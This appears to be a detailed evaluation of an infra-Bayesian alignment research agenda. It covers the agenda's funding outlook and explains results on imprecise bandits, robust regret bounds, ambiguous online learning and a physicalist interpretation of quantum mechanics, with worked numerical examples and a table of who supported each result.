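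CORAL will have to replace this money by about the end of 2027, and several of the agenda's earlier funders are unlikely to help. FTX is gone, a donor lottery hands out its money only once, and MIRI has turned away from mathematical research. The Long-Term Future Fund, which once paid Kosoy directly, has closed (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*), and a new Transformative AI Fund has taken its place. AISI thought it was unlikely to run another programme like the Alignment Project in 2026, but expected to offer other grants to academics.

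ALTER's own funding is somewhat more secure. It tentatively runs until the end of 2028, provided ALTER can finalise new grants. ALTER should therefore still be able to employ Kosoy after 2027 if CORAL can find the money for her salary.

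## Regret bounds for agents that face a set of possible probabilities

Since 2024 Kosoy and her co-authors have published regret bounds for agents whose hypotheses are credal sets instead of exact probabilities. The first bounds covered a simple repeated choice, and Appel helped extend them to a much wider range of decisions. The latest paper is about whether a computer could do this kind of learning in a reasonable time.

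### A bandit problem with an adversary

Learning theorists mostly study two versions of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, which is unrealistic if conditions change from day to day. In the adversarial version, rewards can change arbitrarily, but useful regret bounds require either a small number of arms or rewards that vary in a regular way from one arm to the next.

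Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, combines features of both. Each arm has a credal set that never changes. The agent knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm, but it does not know which hypothesis is true. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent chooses an arm.
2. An adversary chooses any distribution from that arm's credal set, and may take everything that has happened so far into account.
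3. The agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and calculates its reward.

The adversary stands for whatever is too complicated to model. In one of Kosoy's examples, a controller sets a city's traffic lights each day. It assumes that residents make a constant number of leisure trips on average, but cannot predict how many trips will be to the beach and how many to the cinema.

Suppose the lights on both roads are red for 30 seconds and green for 30. The average wait is then 7.5 seconds, no matter how many drivers take each road. If the beach road instead gets 20 seconds of red and 40 of green, and the cinema road gets the reverse, the average wait is 3.3 seconds on the way to the beach and 13.3 on the way to the cinema. On a rainy day everyone goes to the cinema and waits 13.3 seconds on average, so the equal setting gives these drivers the better guarantee.

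### Regret against the value of the game

Kosoy treats each round as a zero-sum game between the agent and the adversary. The value of the game, V, is the highest expected reward that the agent could guarantee if it knew the true credal sets:

V = max over arms x of [ min over distributions P in the credal set of x of the expected reward ]

regret(T) = T × V − expected total reward against the worst adversary

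Suppose arm A's mean reward lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and arm B's between 0.6 and 0.7. The benchmark is the higher of the two minimums, 0.6 a round, or 60 over 100 rounds. An agent that earns 55 over those rounds has a regret of 5.

An agent could end up there by trusting its early experience, for example by trying each arm for ten rounds and then staying with the better one. Suppose the adversary at first sets average rewards of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, then lowers A to 0.5 once the agent has settled on it. Over 100 rounds, the agent earns 9 + 6 + 40 = 55. Its regret keeps growing by 0.1 a round and reaches 995 after 10,000 rounds.

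An agent that always plays B has no regret, even if the adversary would give a reward of 0.9 whenever A was played. Standard adversarial theory measures regret against the best single arm in hindsight, so it would count the 30 points the agent missed over 100 rounds as regret. Kosoy accepts a weaker benchmark in exchange for assuming less about the arms. In her setting, the comparison in hindsight is not well defined, because the adversary responds only to the arm the agent chose.

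### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's main theorem applies to hypotheses that consist of linear equations for the average outcome, such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to 0.8 on average". The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome that does not change too abruptly.

Her algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), starts with every hypothesis in the class and works in cycles:

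1. Find the remaining hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward, and select the arm that provides it.
2. Play that arm repeatedly and average the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to narrow the set of hypotheses substantially.
3. Discard the hypotheses that fit the average too poorly, and begin the next cycle.

The tolerance in the last step shrinks with the square root of the number of plays, so four times as many plays halve it.

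The algorithm works because the agent can safely act on the most optimistic hypothesis in its set. The true hypothesis very probably stays in the set, so the most optimistic one guarantees at least V. If the average outcome fits the optimistic hypothesis, the agent has earned at least the reward that hypothesis guarantees. If it does not fit, the agent can discard hypotheses. An adversary could behave forever as though a false hypothesis were true, and the agent would then never discover the truth, but it would lose no reward as a result.

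### The bound and its size

The theorem limits the algorithm's expected regret, up to constants and logarithmic factors, to

(R / S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T + Z² × C

The quantities are:

- T, the number of rounds
- Z, the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, which grows with the number of unknown parameters
- W, the number of linear equations each hypothesis imposes on the average outcome
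- C, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards
- R, a limit on how much a small error in the average outcome can grow when the agent translates it into an error about the hypothesis
- S, the "sine", which measures how squarely the solutions of the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes

The sine is easiest to picture when the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the solutions form a straight line. If the line passes 0.6 from the centre, Kosoy's formula gives a sine of at least 0.8. If it passes 0.99 from the centre, the lower bound falls to 0.14, which makes the regret bound almost six times as large. Points on the second line can be very close to the disc but still far from any outcome the hypothesis allows, so small errors mislead the agent more.

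R and S are unusual in bandit theory, but in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy gave examples showing that any bound that grows as a power of T must depend on both. She does not know whether W is necessary. For ordinary stochastic linear bandits, a special case of her setting, other researchers had already proved a bound that grows with Z instead of Z².

The bound does not depend on the number of arms, so there can be infinitely many. This is the main advantage over adversarial bandit theory, which already has good algorithms for problems with few arms, such as the choice between A and B.

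The theorem does not cover that example if the agent sees only its reward. In that case, linear equations can fix the mean reward or leave it unconstrained, but they cannot confine it to a range such as 0.5 to 0.9. When Kosoy tried simple hypotheses of this kind, they often had poor regret bounds. The framework can express more about the reward if the outcome also includes the square and higher powers of the reward.

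Another of her examples shows how large the bound can be. Every month, a doctor sets the doses of several drugs for a patient with three symptoms. One symptom may behave arbitrarily, and five unknown numbers describe how the other two depend on the treatment. Kosoy calculates that Z is 10, W is 5, S is 1 and R is at most 12. The factor in front of √T is then about 4,600. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed T, so the bound is informative only once T is greater than 4,600², or about 21 million months, which is far longer than a patient's lifetime. This calculation leaves out the constants and logarithms, and the algorithm might do much better than its bound.

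### The decision-estimation coefficient

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), presented at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory, extended the theory well beyond linear equations. In this framework, a single decision can be a complete policy for an episode of many steps, and the observation can be everything that happens in the episode. Appel and Kosoy call the hypotheses "robust models".

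Their main tool is the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models with exact probabilities. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, compare its role to that of the VC dimension in classification.

In any round, an agent does well enough if it earns nearly the maximum or gains useful information. It is in difficulty only if some model would make its actions costly and yet produce almost the same observations as the agent's current estimate. The DEC is the largest loss per round that a model of this kind can cause when the agent chooses its actions as well as possible. Foster and colleagues define one version as

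dec(ε) = min over p, max over M of { max over a of f_M(a) − E_p[ f_M(a) ] }

where M must satisfy E_p[ D²(M̄(a), M(a)) ] ≤ ε²

Here p gives the probability that the agent takes each action a, and E_p is the average over those actions. M̄ is the agent's estimate of the world, M is a model in the class, and f_M(a) is the expected reward of action a if M is true. D is the Hellinger distance between two distributions. On Appel and Kosoy's scale, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they can never produce the same outcome.

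An agent might estimate that each of two arms gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, though either arm might give the reward more often. If ε is 0.05 and the agent divides its plays evenly, one arm could give the reward about 60% of the time and still satisfy the condition. The agent would then lose an average of 0.05 a round, because it plays the worse arm half the time. An uneven division would not help, since the arm it played less might be the better one. The DEC is therefore about 0.05, and in this problem it roughly equals ε whenever ε is small.

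Over T rounds, an agent can detect differences as small as about ε = 1/√T. Its unavoidable loss in this problem is then about 1/√T per round, or √T in total. For models with exact probabilities, Foster and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on regret that both have the form T × dec(ε), up to logarithmic factors. Beyond those factors, the bounds differ only in ε, which is somewhat larger in the upper bound because it includes the error from estimating the model. All their results assume that the true model is in the class.

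### Adapting the coefficient to credal sets

In a robust model, M(a) is a credal set, and f_M(a) becomes the worst expected reward over that set. Appel and Kosoy had to change three parts of the definition.

They replaced the ordinary distance with one that has a direction:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of [ min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν) ]

This distance is zero if every distribution in Ψ is also in Φ. For example, if an arm pays either 1 or nothing, an estimate that it pays with probability 0.7 is at distance zero from a model that allows any probability between 0.5 and 0.9, because 0.7 is in that range. The distance in the other direction is not zero, because the model also allows probabilities that don't match the estimate, such as 0.9.

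Appel and Kosoy also changed how the formula counts the agent's reward. The original uses the expected reward under M, but a robust model gives only the worst-case value, and the actual reward may be higher. They therefore use the reward under the estimate M̄ and require a separate proof that M̄ does not overstate it.

The last change softens the limit on distance. In the original formula, a model slightly beyond the limit drops out altogether. When Appel and Kosoy tried to adapt the algorithm that Foster and colleagues had used, they could not prove any regret bound for such models. In their "fuzzy" DEC, the opponent chooses weights μ for the models, which may add up to at most 1:

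dec_f(ε) = min over p, max over μ of E[ max over a′ of f_M(a′) − f_M̄(a) ]

where μ must satisfy E[ D²(M̄(a) → M(a)) ] ≤ ε²

Both expectations average over models weighted by μ and actions weighted by p. A model at twice the permitted squared distance can now have weight one half, so it contributes half its regret instead of none.

### Estimating with a prediction market

The upper bound applies to an algorithm called E2D ("estimations to decisions"). In each round it forms an estimate of the world, then picks its action at random with the probabilities p that minimise the fuzzy DEC. Appel and Kosoy proved that

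regret ≤ 2T × dec_f(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here β bounds the total squared error of the estimates over all T rounds, α bounds the total amount by which they overstate the agent's reward, and each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

A small β would be enough to keep α small if the probabilities were exact, but it may not be with credal sets. Suppose a true model guarantees that an arm pays at least 0.7 on average, and the arm pays 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is fully consistent with the model but is 0.1 too high in every round.

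To control both errors, Appel and Kosoy designed an estimator that imitates a prediction market. Every model in the class has a bettor, and the estimate is the market's odds, which are set to keep the bettors' total wealth constant. If a model is true and the odds keep contradicting it, its bettor steadily gains money. No bettor can own more than the total wealth, so the odds cannot stay wrong for long. An extra bettor, the pessimist, profits whenever the odds overstate the reward, so the odds cannot do that for long either.

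For a finite class of N models, β is ln(2N/δ). With a million models and δ of 1%, the total squared error is at most about 19, regardless of the number of rounds. For infinite classes, Appel and Kosoy group similar models together and widen the credal sets slightly, so that each group needs only one bettor.

### Where the bounds do not meet

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm keeps regret below T raised to a fixed power less than 1, such as T^0.9. They proved that a problem is learnable if good enough estimates are possible and the fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε. If the fuzzy DEC shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the problem.

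This settles which problems are learnable, at least where estimation is manageable, but it often doesn't settle how fast they can be learned. The table shows the two bounds for three rates at which the fuzzy DEC might shrink, ignoring constants, logarithms and the effect of estimation.

| Fuzzy DEC shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | Does not apply |
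| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For the middle row, the best possible algorithm's regret over a million rounds could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 32,000. The corresponding bounds for exact probabilities are much closer together.

### Two special cases

For the linear problems in Kosoy's article, the new method gives a bound proportional to Z instead of Z². The new theorem requires finitely many actions, so applying it to the medical example means rounding doses to a fine grid. With the same figures as before, the rough calculation then falls from 21 million months to 72,000, which is still 6,000 years.

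The other special case is the robust Markov decision process. The agent moves between states, and after each action nature chooses the distribution of the next state and reward from a credal set. The agent plays many episodes of fixed length and starts each from the same state. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, Appel and Kosoy proved a regret bound of

H × √(S³ × A × T)

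up to constants and logarithms. The best earlier result, by Tian and colleagues, grows with T^(2/3), which is faster than √T. But it also grows more slowly with the number of states, so the new bound is an improvement only when there are many episodes. After adjusting for the two papers' different scales of reward, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds roughly S⁷ × A. With 10 states and 5 actions, this takes about 50 million episodes.

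Tian and colleagues also constructed problems of this type in which regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. The maximin benchmark avoids that result by comparing the agent with what it could have guaranteed.

### Which part of realizability remains

In the robust theory, the hypothesis class needs only one hypothesis whose credal sets always include the true distribution, and it does not have to contain the exact environment. The traffic controller does not have to explain why people choose the beach, and an agent among other agents does not have to simulate them if it can find something simpler that is always true of their behaviour.

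The hypothesis must still be right about everything it specifies. If all the controller's hypotheses fix the average number of leisure trips and that average rises during the summer, none of them is true and the theorems give no guarantee. The designers could add a hypothesis that allows anything to happen, which would always be true. But it guarantees only the worst possible reward, so low regret against it is of little use. The theory does not supply hypotheses that are both true and specific enough to be useful, so designers must find them.

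Several hypotheses can be true at once, so the agent is less pessimistic than the maximin rule suggests. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis gets at least about as much reward as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. In the two-arm example, suppose the class also includes the hypothesis that A's mean reward is at least 0.85. If the adversary always gives a reward of 0.9 on A, that hypothesis is also true, and the benchmark rises from 0.6 to 0.85 a round.

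The theory still doesn't cover traps. In both papers the agent starts the same decision problem over in every round or episode, and nothing it does can change the credal sets. The adversary can remember past rounds, so it could represent a person who stops trusting the agent after a lie. But the credal sets would have to allow for this distrust from the first round, and the benchmark would be based on the worst case from the start, so an agent that ruined a good relationship might have no regret.

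### Whether a computer could do it

Neither 2025 paper shows that its algorithm runs in a reasonable time. IUCB has to find the most optimistic hypothesis in a set that may have a complicated shape, and in each round E2D has to solve a minimax problem over all the models.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) takes up this question. ARIA and Coefficient Giving funded the work. Kosoy lists the Technion's mathematics faculty and CORAL as her affiliations, and Vinayak Pathak lists CORAL. Pathak therefore seems to have joined CORAL's team of two, though a listed affiliation does not prove employment.

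They found an efficient algorithm for one version of the linear problem, in which the possible arms and the possible outcomes each fill a ball and the reward is a linear function of both. Its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds, T, and the size of the problem's description. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is known to be the best possible.

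The algorithm uses an ellipsoid to describe the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen, and enlarges it when new averages do not fit. A simpler version plays each chosen arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking the average, and has a regret bound of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. The improved version checks after every round and moves on as soon as the mismatch is large enough. Over a million rounds, this reduces the bound from around 10,000 to around 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

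The algorithm has to choose the arm with the best worst case. Kosoy and Pathak rewrote the inner search for the worst outcome as a maximisation, which turned the task into a single quadratic problem with a small, fixed number of constraints. An algorithm that Daniel Bienstock published in 2016 solves such problems in polynomial time.

Kosoy and Pathak proved most of the T^(2/3) result themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then improved it to √T, working from their accumulated notes.

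They also proved that three modest changes make the problem NP-hard:

- The outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball.
- The arms fill a general polytope, a shape with flat faces, instead of a ball.
- The equations in each hypothesis depend on the product of the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis's parameters.

The change to a simplex matters most, because a simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Kosoy's 2025 article describes this as a natural special case, and the medical example belongs to it. NP-hardness concerns how computing time grows in the worst case, so problems with few outcomes or helpful structure may still be manageable. But the result rules out an efficient algorithm for the whole class, unless every NP problem has one.

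In all three cases, calculating the best arm is NP-hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which learning is hard even though planning is easy, so a faster planning method would not always be enough.

For robust Markov decision processes, nobody yet knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows as √T. Such an algorithm exists for the related case in which the agent can see its opponent's moves, but Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural when the opponent represents the unpredictable part of the world. Kosoy and Pathak hope their techniques will help with the general framework.

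## Learning with several allowed answers, and a physicalist reading of quantum mechanics

The regret bounds are about reward-seeking agents, but an agent also needs to predict a world it only partly understands. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction alone, without rewards or probabilities. A year earlier, Szucs had tested infra-Bayesian physicalism, another part of the agenda, on the question of what quantum mechanics describes.

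### Predictions that list several answers

In ordinary online learning, a learner sees a case, predicts its label and then sees the true label, round after round. The theory assumes that every case has one correct label. Kosoy's first counterexample is a moving car. Physics and the car's design limit where it can be a moment from now, but they do not determine what the driver will do. In her setting, a hypothesis therefore gives each case a set of possible labels. The syntax of a programming language works the same way. In Python, only "=" can follow "2=", whereas many symbols can follow "2==", but not "#".

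The learner also predicts a set. Its prediction is correct if

observed label ∈ prediction ⊆ labels that the true hypothesis allows

In Kosoy's terms, the learner makes an overconfidence mistake when its prediction omits the observed label, and an underconfidence mistake when its prediction includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. If only overconfidence counted as a mistake, the learner could always list every label and never be wrong.

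Suppose a car reaches the same junction in every round and can go left, straight on or right. Hypothesis A allows left and straight, and hypothesis B allows straight and right. If B is true, the possible results include:

| Prediction | The car goes straight | The car goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Correct | Overconfident |
| Straight, right | Correct | Correct |
| Left, straight | Underconfident | Both mistakes |
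| Left, straight, right | Underconfident | Underconfident |

When the true hypothesis is unknown, a learner should begin by predicting "straight" alone. Its only mistake comes when the car first turns. That turn refutes one of the hypotheses, so the learner can then predict exactly what the other allows. No learner can guarantee zero mistakes, because every first prediction is wrong for some outcome under A or B.

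A learner that gambles on A and predicts "left, straight" can do much worse. If B is true and the car always goes straight, every prediction is wrong and the learner never finds out, because it sees where the car went but not where it could have gone.

The cautious strategy makes at most K − 1 mistakes on any finite class of K hypotheses. The learner predicts only the labels that all surviving hypotheses allow, so each mistake refutes at least one of them.

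### Three rates of error

Kosoy's main result describes how the number of mistakes grows with the number of rounds, N, for the best possible learner facing the worst possible sequence. In ordinary online learning, the number either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Ambiguous learning adds a third possibility, in which the number grows without limit but more slowly than N.

In the version published at COLT, Kosoy (2026) sorts hypothesis classes by two numbers. The first, the Littlestone dimension (L), is standard in online learning. Here it is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force when the learner must predict the whole set of allowed labels and is then shown that set. Kosoy introduces the second, the ambiguous Littlestone dimension (AL), which she defines with a tree of cases and possible labels. She proves that it equals the largest number of mistakes an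 adversary can force when the learner sees only one label per round.

| AL | L | Best possible bound on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | A constant, AL |
| Infinite | Finite | √N, up to logarithmic factors |
| Infinite | Infinite | N, a mistake in every round |

There is no fourth row because L is never larger than AL.

One of Kosoy's examples shows how the middle rate arises. The cases are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the labels are 0 and 1. Both labels are possible in every case except one, where only label 1 can occur, and the learner does not know which one. If it saw the full set of allowed labels after each round, it could predict both labels until it met the exception, making only one mistake, so L is 1.

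But the learner sees only one label. If label 1 keeps occurring in the same case, that case may be the exception, or the adversary may be holding back the 0. A learner that keeps predicting both labels makes an underconfidence mistake in every round if the case is the exception. If it predicts only 1, the adversary can produce a 0, making the prediction an overconfidence mistake, and then move on to a new case the learner knows nothing about.

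A reasonable compromise is to wait until label 1 has occurred m times in a case, with no 0, and then predict only 1. The learner then makes at most m underconfidence mistakes, all in the exceptional case, and each overconfidence mistake takes the adversary at least m + 1 rounds to set up. The total is at most

m + N/(m + 1)

A learner that waits for 99 occurrences makes at most 199 mistakes over 10,000 rounds. A learner that never waits, or one that waits forever, could make 10,000. Kosoy proved that whenever AL is infinite, an adversary can force any learner to make about √N mistakes in N rounds, which is about 100 here.

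The highest rate applies when experience with one case doesn't help with the next. If each new case can have any set of allowed labels, the adversary can keep presenting new cases and cause a mistake every time.

Partial feedback can also lead to many more mistakes when the class is finite. With 1,024 hypotheses, L is at most 10, because a learner that sees the full set can eliminate half the hypotheses with each mistake. With partial feedback, an adversary can force 1,023 mistakes in a finite version of Kosoy's example with 1,024 cases, given about a million rounds.

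For the middle rate, Kosoy designed an algorithm that assigns a weight to every hypothesis the observations have not refuted. It includes a label in its prediction only if hypotheses with a large enough share of the weight allow that label. Whenever a prediction would have been underconfident under some hypothesis, the algorithm raises that hypothesis's weight. Ordinary weighted voting instead takes weight away from hypotheses that predict badly. The extra weight protects the learner because a hypothesis under which it has made many mistakes gains influence until the learner narrows its predictions.

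Other researchers had already found the same three rates in "apple tasting", where a learner answers 0 or 1 and finds out the truth only when it answers 1, much as a person has to bite an apple to know if it is good. Kosoy proved that every apple-tasting problem can be translated into an ambiguous one with the same best bound. She credits Shay Moran with suggesting that she look at apple tasting. MIRI, Effective Ventures, ARIA and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation funded the work.

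The paper assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class. One of Kosoy's examples is an app that learns which emojis could suit a conversation. A user who even once picks an emoji that makes no sense in the conversation would break the assumption. Kosoy reports that her first attempts to drop the assumption suggest that the usual methods do not work without it. The bounds also limit only the number of mistakes, so a learner that meets them might need far too much computing time.

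### Putting partial models together

When Kosoy announced the paper, a reader asked why someone trying to solve alignment would need it. She answered that it was her first rigorous attempt at compositional learning theory. In her funding application, she writes that learners could need exponentially less data and computation if they exploited the way the world is built from parts. She adds that the theory might lead to competitors to deep learning that have strong guarantees.

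An agent can learn about a world made of parts by modelling one part at a time. The theory then has to define what a partial model is and when it is correct. Infra-Bayesianism has a definition, but it handles whatever the model leaves open with the maximin rule, which depends on the reward. Kosoy expects building a model step by step to depend much less on what the agent wants. Partial models that specify a set of allowed labels do not involve reward, and they are easy to combine. For example, if A and B in the junction example were both true, the car could only go straight.

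Kosoy has found that AL behaves well under some ways of splitting a hypothesis class into parts, but she left these results out of the paper. Her attempts to get efficient compositional algorithms from the framework had produced little by mid-2025, and she was more optimistic about other approaches. Her work with Appel on robust decisions also suggested that an easier problem, in which the learner predicts one label instead of a set, might be more natural. Kosoy and Pathak describe an existing framework of this sort, by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, in which the learner only has to name one label that the true hypothesis allows. At the junction, such a learner could always answer "straight" and never learn which turn is possible.

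The paper therefore settles a well-defined question in learning theory, but its use for the agenda is still uncertain, even in its author's view.

### What an agent should believe about a quantum world

Hypotheses in infra-Bayesian physicalism describe the world itself, so they must be able to express quantum mechanics. Physicists agree on how to calculate with quantum mechanics but not on what it describes. A quantum state assigns each possible measurement result a number called an amplitude. Under the *Born rule*, the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size, so amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give probabilities of 36% and 64%. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the state "collapses" after a measurement to match the result.

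In a review of Szucs's work, Kosoy granted that the Copenhagen interpretation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict observations. But she objected that if an agent cares about something it will never observe, the interpretation gives it no way to calculate how well an action serves that goal.

She also criticizes the main alternatives. The many-worlds interpretation drops the collapse, so every result occurs in its own branch of reality, but she thinks it has no principled rule for how likely an observer is to see each result. The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation adds definite particle positions guided by the quantum state. It supplies probabilities, but it conflicts with relativity and requires everything an agent observes to depend on positions alone.

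*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies Kosoy's theory to a deliberately simple agent, which consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step the agent measures its environment, records the result and acts. Agent and environment together form one quantum system that never collapses. Szucs describes beliefs about this system with three assumptions:

- Every measurement that anyone could make on the whole system has the probabilities given by the Born rule.
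- The results of different measurements may be correlated in any way.
- Nothing is known about which policy the agent follows.

The second assumption produces a credal set. If two measurements each have a 50% chance of giving "yes", the chance that both give "yes" can be anything from 0 to 50%. Szucs does not narrow this range because quantum mechanics has no joint probabilities for measurements that exclude each other, such as exact position and exact momentum.

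The next step is to work out which computations such a world contains. For this, Kosoy and Appel had introduced the *bridge transform* in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. It turns a belief about computations and physical states into a belief about which computations the physical world runs. Roughly, the world contains a program's output if the physical facts would not fit a different output. In Szucs's model, the program is the agent's policy. If the world contains the policy's response to a particular series of observations, a copy of the agent has made those observations.

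### What Szucs derived

Szucs calculates the highest probability, over the credal set, that *no* copy of the agent has made a given series of observations. The highest probability that some copy has made them is always 1, and so not useful, because one can always extend the description of the world to include such a copy.

Several copies of the agent with different memories can exist at once, so Szucs regards the result as a form of many-worlds interpretation. Szucs's quantity can also differ from the Copenhagen probability that the observations do not occur. Both results are less simple than hoped, and both arise even in the smallest interesting case, with one quantum bit, two possible actions and a single step.

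Szucs proved a weaker connection, with upper and lower bounds on the probability that no copy of the agent sees a given set of observations. The bounds force this probability towards 1 as the Copenhagen probability of the observations goes to 0, and towards 0 as the observations become certain. For example, if an agent measures 1,000 quantum coin flips with even odds, the Copenhagen probability of 600 or more heads is less than one in a billion, so the probability that no copy sees such a run can be almost 1. In the usual many-worlds picture, some copy certainly sees it. Kosoy concludes that only some branches contain a copy of the agent and that, as long as the branches do not interfere with one another, each copy's statistical tests will tend to confirm the standard quantum probabilities.

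Szucs assumed the Born rule for each measurement, so this agreement does not explain the rule. His theorem extends the rule from measurement results to the question of which observers exist, where many-worlds theorists have had trouble justifying it.

Szucs also compared which decisions are best under each interpretation. If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, a policy that is best under one interpretation is nearly best under the other in the long run. But if the first observation decides everything that follows, the predicted losses can differ permanently, because physicalism tends to give more weight to the branches where the agent does well.

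The recommendations clearly differ in a thought experiment called Wigner's friend. The friend measures a particle inside a closed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. If the laboratory never collapses and the friend follows a certain fixed policy, Wigner is certain to get one particular result. A friend who believes that the first measurement collapsed the laboratory expects Wigner to get either of two results with even odds. If the friend wants to prevent one of Wigner's results and can influence the laboratory through their actions, the two beliefs lead to different policies. The physicalist calculation, which Szucs only outlines, picks the policy that is best if there was no collapse.

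### Objections and limits

A commenter asked whether the approach simply represents quantum states as probability distributions, and how it could then account for interference. Kosoy replied that no theorem rules out a probabilistic description, and that the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation is an example. Bell's inequality rules out only *local* theories of this kind, in which influences never travel faster than light. She added that the usual argument from Bell's inequality does not apply to a theory with credal sets and several coexisting worlds, but that she did not know whether hers was local.

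Another commenter defended the Copenhagen interpretation as a consistent tool for prediction, arguing that Wigner and the friend disagree about when the collapse happened but not about anything they measure. This is a fair point about observations already made, but it does not help a friend who has to choose an action before Wigner's measurement and whose odds depend on when the collapse happens. The same commenter doubted that a theory in which only information exists could explain consciousness, a question that Szucs's theorems do not address.

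One reader asked why physicalism was needed if infra-Bayesian decision theory could be applied to any precise interpretation. The reply was that an agent could weight a set of possible worlds by their Born probabilities and minimise its expected loss, but the result would depend on how it had divided reality into worlds. Physicalism is meant to avoid this by basing the loss on which computations run, whatever physical description the agent uses. This requires translating every goal into a statement about computations, which Szucs acknowledges can be difficult.

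The model is also less physicalist than the theory behind it. Szucs separates the agent from its environment by hand and makes the policy the only computation in the world, although the theory was meant to give the agent no special place. A fuller version would start from physics and identify the agent within it, using a "theory of origin" that nobody had yet formalised.

Kosoy called the work a "milestone result" and said she had not been sure it would succeed until Szucs worked out the details. She had contributed several of the core ideas, so her assessment is not independent. She also warned that the results would need rechecking for the newer version of physicalism, which drops the monotonicity principle.

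### Ambidistributions and other unfinished work

Ambidistributions, the subject of Kosoy's collaboration with Jean-Marie Droz, describe how much power an agent has over a system. An ambidistribution assigns a value to every possible reward function, roughly the reward the agent can guarantee if it acts well. Kosoy's definition has three conditions:

- Raising the reward for some outcomes never lowers the value.
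- Multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number.
- Adding a constant to all rewards adds the same constant to the value.

The table is for an agent that controls a lamp, watches a fair coin and knows nothing about the weather. It shows what the agent can guarantee if it gets a reward of 1 for an event, or for the event's absence.

| Event | Value if rewarded for the event | Value if rewarded for its absence |
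|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on | 1 | 1 |
| The coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It rains | 0 | 0 |

The two values always add up to 1 under an ordinary probability distribution. With a credal set and the maximin rule, they can add up to less than 1 but never more, so a credal set alone cannot represent the agent's control of the lamp.

Kosoy uses ambidistributions to define precisely when an environment has no traps. The condition is that, for every reward function, the agent's long-run prospects in any state it reaches are at least as good as they were at the start. She claims that agents can learn in all finite robust Markov decision processes that meet this condition. This would go beyond her published bounds, which assume that the agent repeatedly restarts from the same situation. But she presented the theory in an informal note, warning that she had not written out all the proofs, and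 some of its statements are conjectures.

ALTER named no new result at the end of 2025. Work finished in 2026 includes the COLT version of the ambiguous learning paper and the October paper with Pathak on efficient algorithms. The other two research areas in Kosoy's funding application, metacognitive agents and interaction between several agents, are further from completion. She hopes the theory of metacognitive agents will lead to a formal account of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself.

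## How useful the research is, and how much of it is due to ALTER

Kosoy and Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism and its physicalist extension before ALTER announced its launch in June 2022, so ALTER deserves no credit for the core of the theory. Later results are harder to attribute, because ALTER, its American sister project, two universities and several funders supported the same few people at overlapping times.

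### Who supported each result

| Result | Authors | Date | Employer or institution at the time | Support or help acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalist reading of quantum mechanics | Szucs | 2023–2024 | ALTER-US | Kosoy's ideas and mentorship |
| Running time of string machines | Cataltepe and Kosoy | 2024 | MATS, for Cataltepe | BERI |
| *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | Kosoy | Thesis 2024, article 2025 | Hebrew University for the thesis; ALTER and the Technion for the article | MIRI, Effective Ventures, a Hebrew University scholarship |
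| Regret bounds for robust decisions | Appel and Kosoy | 2025 | ALTER-US, later CORAL, for Appel; ALTER and the Technion for Kosoy | MIRI, Effective Ventures, ARIA, Survival and Flourishing Corporation |
| Ambiguous online learning | Kosoy | 2025, revised 2026 | ALTER, CORAL and the Technion | The same four funders |
| Efficient algorithms for robust bandits | Kosoy and Pathak | 2026 | ALTER, CORAL and the Technion for Kosoy; CORAL for Pathak | ARIA, Coefficient Giving |

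None of the five papers thanks ALTER, but this means little because researchers usually thank the original funder rather than the organisation that administers the money. For example, ALTER used ARIA's money to pay Kosoy a salary.

Two of the other acknowledgements are ambiguous. Effective Ventures managed the donor lottery that promised ALTER money for a new researcher, but it was also the legal home of the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid Kosoy directly. The Survival and Flourishing Corporation has a similar name to the fund that awarded ALTER money in 2023, so Kosoy and Appel may be thanking it for money that ALTER obtained.

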